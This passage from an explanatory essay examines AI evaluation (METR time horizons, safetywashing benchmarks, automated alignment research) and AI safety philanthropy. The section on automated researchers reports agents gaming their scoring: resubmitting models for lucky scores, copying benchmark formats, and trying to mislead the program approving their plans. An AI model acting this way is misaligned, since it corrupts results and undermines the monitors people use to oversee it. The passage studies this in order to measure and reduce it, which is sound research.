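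Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports METR's original finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. Forecasters adopted the measure quickly because hours mean more to most people than a percentage on a test. The first version of *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress, relied on horizon trends. METR also became part of companies' own safety procedures. According to its *November 2025 progress report*, METR assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before their release and planned to base assessments partly on capability tests and extrapolation.

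Extrapolations depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from a four-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours requires about 5.4 doublings. That takes a little over three years if the horizon doubles every seven months, but less than two years if it doubles every four.

In 2026, the measure stopped working well for the best models. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and fixed or removed some tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. In its *February 2026 progress report*, it called the new set "nearly saturated", and by May it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

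METR can only locate a model's horizon if the model fails often enough. If a model completes 28 of the 31 longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the other three, and one of those may have a faulty scoring program. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. If three people each need 40 hours for one task, METR must pay for 120 hours of skilled work to get a single value of *t*.

METR published an update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added longer tasks and some that require judgement. The models did worse on judgement than on coding. They were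 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### How far to trust the horizon

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder by the same amount. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires, although the chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

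*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), examines METR's figures for how long its tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, but some come from very few attempts, and some are estimates for tasks that no one completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 16 hours could be 7 or 37. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them.

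One possible error could also affect the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. The horizons of recent models, which depend most on hard tasks, would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

A correct calculation can still mislead if the tasks are unlike real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend in METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in this work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Automatically checked benchmark tasks need a clear definition of success, which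 much research work lacks. A few months at one company cannot establish a long-term trend, and staff may delegate different tasks as models improve. Still, this comparison is closer to what forecasters want to know than another test on the original tasks would be.

### When a safety score measures general capability

A safety benchmark can mislead if models score better on it simply by becoming more capable. A company can then train a larger model and present the higher score as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how many common safety benchmarks have this problem.

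They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put the tests on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then found the weighted sum of scores along which the models differed most. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.) For model *i*, with standardised scores *z*, this gives

capability score = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

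This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and *m* models have no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

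The table gives some of the actual results. A positive figure means that more capable models tend to look safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
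| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks ranked models much as another capability test would. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the study, says that around half of the benchmarks had high correlations. Ren and colleagues could not reliably predict which ones from arguments about what each was supposed to measure. Hendrycks, a co-author of the study, had led the earlier team that created ETHICS, so the study reported an unflattering result about his own work.

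A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as its questions. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that always claims certainty and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better Brier score of 0.10. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with Brier scores and a 20.1% correlation with a measure of calibration error alone.

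Their test has limits. It covered models with half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters, and such a wide range strengthens correlations. Among only the best models of one year, differences in scores on the same benchmark might reflect safety much more. A high correlation with capability also doesn't make a property unimportant. Users benefit if models become more truthful as they become more capable, but that trend gives little reason to fund separate research on truthfulness. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, since one full of random errors would also have a low correlation.

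Their main recommendation is that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, which is easy to do. Reporting it would at least have warned people that a model could score higher on several popular safety benchmarks without becoming safer than its size and training would predict. Researchers call this a lack of differential progress.

### What score-chasing leaves out

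Benchmarks can also narrow a field. If a field judges work by whether it sets a record, the safest choice for a researcher is to make a small change to the current record holder. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of machine learning methods competed on roughly equal terms. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it. After AlexNet's victory in 2012, neural network research grew explosively while the number of papers on the other families stopped growing, a result Koch and Peterson call a monoculture.

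But researchers had used benchmarks for 25 years before this happened, so benchmarks can't be the only cause. Koch and Peterson also point to graphics processors, very large datasets, and companies that found larger models a more dependable investment than new ideas.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, worry about ideas whose use appears only later. They borrow "exaptation", the biological term for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another, such as the jaw bones of early mammals that became part of the middle ear. One of their examples is neural networks, which were out of favour for a long time after rival methods did better on the benchmarks of the late 1990s. Researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, but older statistical methods held the records until better hardware and more data arrived.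 An idea can be useful later only if somebody keeps working on it through such a period.

They think the problem is worse for safety because there is a correct answer to whether a program has recognised a dog, but people still have to work out the criteria for whether a system is aligned. They would keep benchmarks but add longer-term funding and venues for work that can't be compared using existing scores.

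These examples show that benchmarks sometimes undervalue good ideas, but they don't show how often this happens. Most neglected papers stay neglected. Benchmarks have also drawn attention to neglected ideas. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but it took DARPA's contest to make the linguists who had mocked them pay attention.

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) suggests a different standard for such work. A researcher would state an idea about how models behave, say what pattern it predicts in a modern model, and design a small experiment to look for that pattern. Reviewers would judge the experiment by whether it could have contradicted the idea. The original study of emergent misalignment nearly fits this description, although the effect was discovered by accident, and many researchers built on the study without a leaderboard.

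The best defence of benchmarks is that their rankings of models hold up well on new data. An article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems makes this point while accepting most of the criticisms of benchmarks. Methods that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The accuracy figures, however, did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

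Benchmark rankings help someone choose between two training methods, but they are much less helpful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because the safest of five models may still be dangerous. Most safety decisions depend on how safe a model is in absolute terms, which benchmarks measure badly.

Language models have made even rankings less stable. Some models have trained on material close to the test, which can put a worse model ahead. Combining many tasks into one ranking can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. Adding up the ranks gives A 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A leads. Now add two models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead.

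### When AI systems chase the score

AI agents can try hundreds of methods a month, far more than the few that people can try. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

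For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, write a short paper describing a method, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

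A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The program combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which gives a low score to a method that neglects any one benchmark. For example, closing 81% of one gap and 1% of another gives an ordinary average of 41% but a geometric mean of 9%. The program disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability. The agents never saw the test questions.

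The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. Methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

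For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. Among 150 equally good methods, random error alone would typically put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above their true value. A fairer contest would give people the same feedback and computing power, though this would be expensive. The people cost about $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for the agents.

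The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better. The agents had clear targets because other people had spent years defining the failures and building the benchmarks. The agents also tended to settle on familiar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

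In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider tasks that have no such targets. They argue that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then be confident that an unsafe model was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

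Agents also looked for shortcuts on the measurable tasks. A monitoring program flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None became a method that the team reported. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The 2.4% also excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

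Automation makes a good metric more valuable, because each benchmark can now guide thousands of experiments instead of a few dozen. It also makes flaws more harmful. Suppose one method in 500 exploits a flaw in the benchmark and scores higher than any legitimate method. A team that tries ten methods has about a 2% chance of finding such an exploit and mistaking it for the best solution, while agents that try 1,600 have about a 96% chance. A flaw that human researchers might not run into for years could therefore determine the result of an automated search in its first week.

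Hidden benchmarks and varied audits reduce this risk, since a method that exploits one flaw will probably do badly on a test without that flaw. They don't help with a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues propose building a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them in November, so for now this work depends on people.

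## How funders seek outsized impact

People who build benchmarks, train newcomers or evaluate models need funding, often years before anyone can tell whether their work was useful. The largest philanthropic funder in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Coefficient Giving had donated $330 million to the field by 2023. In 2026 it expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI, plus more from other donors it advises.

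### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains the funder's approach with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. To get the expected value of a grant, multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

certain grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented

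risky grant: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. It suits fields in which a few projects produce most of the impact, as seems to be the case in research.

The funder's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the research that led to the contraceptive pill. Famous successes don't show how many similar bets failed. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in its original 2016 essay on the subject, but replied that few philanthropists were prominent enough in these areas to be candidates at all. That is a fair point about those donors, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary risky grant succeeds.

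Coefficient Giving doesn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement when it chooses what to fund. It asks whether a problem is important, whether other funders neglect it, and whether there is a workable way to make progress on it. Neglect matters because an idea with good evidence and wide appeal probably already has funding. The funder also looks for people with strong track records. It tries to hire staff who know a subject deeply and usually defers to their judgment instead of seeking consensus, since committees tend to reject unusual ideas. It considers the best and worst plausible results of each grant, and it does not fund a project if nobody can say what success would look like.

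This last rule is stricter than the 2016 essay's advice to back strong leaders with few or no conditions where possible. The two are compatible if a leader sets clear goals and is free to change the plan. But someone exploring a confused area may not be able to describe success in advance, so the rule could exclude some of the work that Soares thinks matters most.

Coefficient Giving also warns that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. It sees this as a practical reason to sometimes prefer a safer grant over a risky one that looks better on paper. Choosing the proposals with the highest estimates can produce this optimism even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose that 20 proposals would each prevent 500 deaths, and the funder's estimate for each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 250 and 750. The highest estimate will average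 about 726, so a funder that picks that proposal will prevent about a third fewer deaths than it expected. Estimates for speculative projects have larger errors, so these projects are more likely to reach the top of the list by mistake.

A funder's skill at choosing grants is also hard to judge from its results. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of a hit, ten grants will produce no hits about 35% of the time. A worse funder, whose grants each have only a 5% chance, will still get at least one hit from ten about 40% of the time. Coefficient Giving asks its staff to forecast how each grant will do and tracks the forecasts, which gives it more to learn from than a count of hits.

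Some of its bets outside AI have done very well. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's laboratory, which wanted to design proteins with machine learning methods that were then unproven. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other bets have disappointed. It paid for work on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a mosquito population, but the technology has not yet saved anyone from malaria. After COVID-19 it supported campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the proposed spending.

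### When to spread bets and when to concentrate them

A funder can reduce the risk of ending up with nothing by making bets that don't all depend on the same thing. With ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success,

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the projects are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one success is only 10%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases.

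Real projects fall between these extremes. Suppose ten projects all assume that people can learn to read a model's intentions from its internal activity. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each project has an independent 20% chance of success if it is true, each project has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%, compared with about 65% if the projects' 10% chances were fully independent. Ten grants to ten organisations can therefore offer much less protection than they appear to.

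How much this matters depends on the value of a second success. If every success is worth as much as the first, the correlated and independent projects have the same expected value. But if the field needs one reliable way to control advanced AI, and a second would add little, the independent projects are worth up to 6.5 times as much.

Hendrycks and Woodside want the field to diversify while individual researchers specialise in what they do best. They think safety researchers' early concentration on reinforcement learning shows what goes wrong when too many people make the same judgement. They also point out that a field with several lines of research can start work without first settling every dispute about how AI will develop.

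One interpretability researcher objected that the comparison with finance is misleading because investors diversify to reduce variation, even if that lowers their average return. Someone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should care only about how much the total risk falls. The researcher also thought that research may have increasing returns at first, because it is very hard to work on a subject alone, and that an alignment method might be useless until it is fully mature. In that case, spreading money thinly could leave every agenda unfinished.

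Both arguments can be right, depending on how much an agenda can achieve with part of the budget. Suppose an agenda has a 40% chance of success with the whole budget and a 10% chance with half. Splitting the budget between two such agendas gives a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of at least one success, so the funder should concentrate on one. If each agenda instead has a 30% chance with half the budget, the chance of at least one success is 51%, and the funder should split the money. The two strategies are equally good when each agenda has about a 23% chance with half the budget. These figures assume that the agendas are independent, and correlation would strengthen the case for concentrating.

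Nobody has measured these returns for AI safety, but the argument for concentrating funding is strongest for small budgets. A donor with $200,000 may do best by fully funding one researcher. A funder with hundreds of millions can bring many research agendas up to a workable size, and is more likely to reach the point where another million adds little to any one of them.

### Open calls, renewals and recruited founders

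An open call lets a funder describe the work it wants and wait for people to propose it. Coefficient Giving's early 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word outline, so someone new to the field could find out with little effort whether the funder was interested.

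The call listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. The favourites included tests of whether a model fakes good behaviour during training, and methods for estimating how often a model would do something too rare to find by sampling. Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for three areas, one of which was entirely new approaches to aligning a superintelligence. A new approach could be the funder's biggest hit, but speculative proposals are the hardest to judge, and Coefficient Giving said its list favoured areas that its evaluators knew.

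The technical call closed as planned on 15 April 2025, although the funder accepted some late applications until July. The call was only part of that year's spending. The funder's technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's description of fellowships on the team.

Renewing and expanding grants to groups that have done well takes less guesswork. The funder can see what a group did with its last grant, including unpublished results. The funder's staff now pay special attention to scaling up their strongest grantees. But renewals can reinforce an early advantage. A group may have good results because it received money first, as the study of applicants who narrowly won or missed grants suggests, and a group that was never funded has no results to show.

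Open calls and renewals don't help if nobody proposes the work. In active grantmaking, a funder identifies a gap, decides what kind of organisation could fill it, and recruits someone to run it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff wanted, among other things, a credible scorecard of AI companies, tools for checking compliance with AI agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. They were looking for auditors before that summer's incidents made companies want them too. Creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application, because someone has to study the problem, find a founder and help the new group start.

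Coefficient Giving has deliberately moved toward active grantmaking. It closed its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance on 25 January 2026 and said its staff would spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. It would have preferred to do this while keeping the call open. Active grantmaking works well when the staff identify the right gaps. Closing the call saved time, but it also removed a way for outsiders to suggest ideas the staff had not thought of.

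### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

While recruiting in spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI teams argued that the field now needed grantmakers more than money. They expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. They said that if they hired one fewer person, that money would usually remain unspent for another year.

A critic replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that gives away millions after hiring people to investigate applications for a month or two, as he has done himself. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if such quick judgements are good enough, and that otherwise the smaller fund may be doing harm and should stop.

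The leader of one of the hiring teams gave several reasons why a good organisation might lack money. It might want to limit its dependence on one funder, or have only recently found a use for more money. Its next project might be useful but fall below the funder's standard, or it might be waiting for someone at Coefficient Giving to have time to look at it. He added that most of the new staff's time would go to strategy and active grantmaking, which takes much longer than judging applications.

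The criticism is partly right. If a trusted group is only waiting in a queue, a shorter investigation could get money to it sooner. But giving $10 million to each of the critic's five organisations would use only 5% of a $1 billion budget, and the funder already supports most of them. To spend the rest well, the funder needs many more organisations that can absorb large grants, and some of those do not exist yet. So the shortage of grantmakers is probably real for new projects, but for familiar ones it probably comes partly from the funder's choice to investigate them at length.

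The claim that a missing hire leaves millions unspent also exaggerates that person's counterfactual impact, because grants delayed by a year lose only part of their value, even in a field where people expect rapid change.

### A government fund and a panel of recommenders

The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The UK government announced the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, in February 2026 (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, about a fifth. Researchers could get between £50,000 and £1 million each, along with computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team.

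It is unclear whether the Alignment Project will continue in this form. The government said in February that a second round was due, and for a time the UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *Our priority research areas* to expect it in summer 2026. By August, the institute was saying in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

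The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Its yearly total has grown from about $2 million in 2019 to $34.92 million in 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an independent count with a slightly lower total, estimates that about $29 million of the 2025 money went to AI.

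The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks temporary "recommenders" how valuable they think each additional amount of money would be to each applicant. Twelve people did this in 2025. A program then works out how each recommender would spend a share of the budget. Suppose one recommender gives project A a score of 9 and another gives it 1, while both give project B a 6. A committee that averaged the scores would choose B, but if each recommender controls part of the money, A can get funding from the one who scored it 9. The fund also gives the group's average view some weight by including a "synthetic mean recommender", according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

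Each round takes six to eight months, so the fund also offers smaller "speculation grants", most of which reach applicants within a month of approval. It also promises to match what some grantees raise from other donors, sometimes at two dollars for every dollar raised, to help them depend less on the fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* assigns $14 million to $28 million of this to the main round, and the rest to separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The total may be higher, since the fund has often exceeded its estimates. In 2024, for example, the fund predicted that its main round would distribute $5 million to $15 million, but the round distributed $19.86 million.

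| Funder | Main source of money | Latest sum | How it finds projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Good Ventures | About $1 billion expected for AI in 2026 | Specialist staff renew grants, judge proposals and recruit founders |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | Over £27 million in its first round | Open call, now closed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $20–40 million expected in 2026, not all for AI | Temporary recommenders judge applications |

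### Whether money can redirect a field

A funder that wants to shift a field has to persuade researchers to do work they would not otherwise have done. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, studies how much this costs. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes reserves money for proposals on topics it chooses. Myers measured how far these topics were from scientists' previous work, and examined how that distance and the money on offer affected who applied. He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. However, targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, and he estimated that this might more than offset the extra cost.

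These scientists worked in biomedicine, where changing topic can mean new equipment and years of new training. Switching may be easier for a machine learning researcher who already studies language models and can start testing them for deception with the same tools. The finding still suggests that a safety funder will get more from its money by describing problems close to what researchers already do, or by supporting students who have not yet chosen a speciality. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* tried to describe such problems, and training programmes such as MATS support such students.

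The terms of a grant can also affect what researchers attempt. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, supports selected scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually pay for a specified project, and a scientist whose project fails will find it harder to get another grant. The paper uses statistical weighting to compare the charity's scientists with similarly accomplished ones who relied on NIH grants.

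The charity's scientists produced about twice as many papers among the top 1% by citations. They also produced about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least cited work from before the appointment. A funder that seeks hits should expect more flops too, because scientists who take more risks will fail more often. But the charity may have recognised promise that the weighting didn't account for, and it also offers prestige and generous support, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from patience alone.

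AI safety funders can apply this only in part. Coefficient Giving expected most single projects in its technical call to last six months to two years, though it also makes multi-year grants so that organisations can hire with confidence. A researcher who expects very powerful AI within three years has good reason to prefer quick results. But funders could tolerate failure in short grants too, by promising to judge a one-year project on whether it was a sensible attempt that taught others something, instead of whether it worked.

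The evidence on whole fields comes mostly from history. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's AI governance programme, published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* in 2017. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* covers fields and movements including bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism, the conservative legal movement, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Muehlhauser concluded that people had already tried most of the obvious methods and that these methods often work. For an academic field, they include funding workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

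Muehlhauser also found large differences in who paid, how actively donors directed the work, and how much growth came from outside causes such as new technology. These differences make it hard to say what money alone achieved. The cases also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because he did not choose them at random from all attempts to build a field.

A field's growth can be a misleading measure of success, as nanotechnology shows. Eric Drexler popularised the word in the 1980s for machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule. When the US government began to spend heavily on nanotechnology around 2000, most of the money went to other work on very small structures and materials. The field grew enormously, but the research Drexler had in mind remained marginal. The same could happen to AI safety if funders pay for anything with that label.

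### What the funder counts as success in AI safety

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists what the funder considers the successes of its first decade in AI. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench and LAB-Bench, sets of cybersecurity and biology tasks, respectively, that evaluators now use to test models before release. It supported Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends, and BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people. It also helped fund MATS.

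The funder's strongest example may be AI control, because other institutions took up the research. It supported Redwood Research's early work on restraining models that try to cause harm, and the UK AI Security Institute now does similar work. This is close to a field-level shift, but a small one so far, since very few conference papers are about control.

The list comes from an appeal to other donors, so it leaves out disappointing grants. Most of the items are things that people made, used or attended, which is good evidence that the grants produced something but weaker evidence that they reduced the risk of a catastrophe. None comes with an estimate of what would have happened without the money. Someone else would probably have built a cybersecurity benchmark eventually, since companies and governments both wanted one. There is a stronger case that the money made a difference for public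 data on AI trends, because few companies would profit from giving it away.

Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and in 2025 it was still catching up. It was glad that another fund had been paying for some of this work in the meantime.

### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's most disputed decision in AI was to give OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still entirely non-profit. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how a leading laboratory approached safety, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

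Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous systems closer. The usual defence, as Campos and Schiff summarise it, is that without the grant OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier than it did. On this view, the grant hardly affected the speed of AI progress, and Open Philanthropy may have gained some say over OpenAI's priorities in return.

The strength of this defence depends on how easily OpenAI could have replaced the money. The $30 million grant was nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI later reported receiving, which totalled about $130 million even though its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, only two years after the grant. If OpenAI would have survived until then without the grant, the grant brought forward some of its early work by months or perhaps a year, and critics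 should not blame it for everything OpenAI has built since.

The benefit is just as hard to establish. OpenAI did important safety research in those years, including early work on learning from human feedback, but Amodei and Christiano already worked there and wanted to do it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. When a later board dismissed Altman in 2023, he was back within days, which suggests a board seat gave less control than it seemed to.

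Under its principles, Coefficient Giving should consider the worst plausible case before making a grant. If the risky grant in its example also had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 250. The worst case for a $30 million grant to a laboratory that set out to build artificial general intelligence was far more serious than wasting the money. One critic of the recent hiring drive said a public account of what went wrong with the grant would do more good than recruiting more talent. Such an account would at least show whether the funder now weighs that kind of harm differently.

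### When one funder dominates

Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies that AI safety and security received roughly $450 million to $750 million from philanthropists that year. The $1 billion that one donor planned for AI in 2026 would exceed that total.

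This makes the funder's blind spots much more harmful. Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay recommends keeping the number of decision-makers small, and ideally letting the person who knows a subject best decide. It also says that the world does better when many people pursue their own ideas and the best ideas win support. These two views are compatible when there are many funders, because one programme officer's mistake then affects only a small part of the field. But when one funder provides most of the money, a mistaken belief held by a few of its staff becomes a shared assumption behind hundreds of grants, so those grants are no longer independent bets.

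Researchers may also adapt their plans to what they think the funder wants, and hesitate to criticise it. The essay anticipated part of this problem. It accepted that staff would sometimes support work their friends liked and outsiders did not, because excluding friends' ideas could mean missing the best grants. It committed staff to telling decision-makers about such connections and looking for opposing views. In August 2017, however, the funder stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it works with, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well these safeguards work.

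The funder does try to support people who disagree with it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe two studies by groups it had funded, one suggesting that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens and one finding no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. They also say the funder gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. In its technical call, the funder asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most popular method in interpretability. A dominant funder can thus broaden a field, but its staff still decide which kinds of disagreement to fund.

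More independent donors would be a better safeguard, and Coefficient Giving has asked for them. Some groups insist that no more than half of their money come from any one source. If such a group has reached its limit with Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Good Ventures also chooses not to fund some work, such as that of some conservative AI policy groups. Coefficient Giving says that, partly for these reasons, it can usually recommend grants for outside donors to make that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. It made that estimate while asking for donations, but its reasons are plausible.

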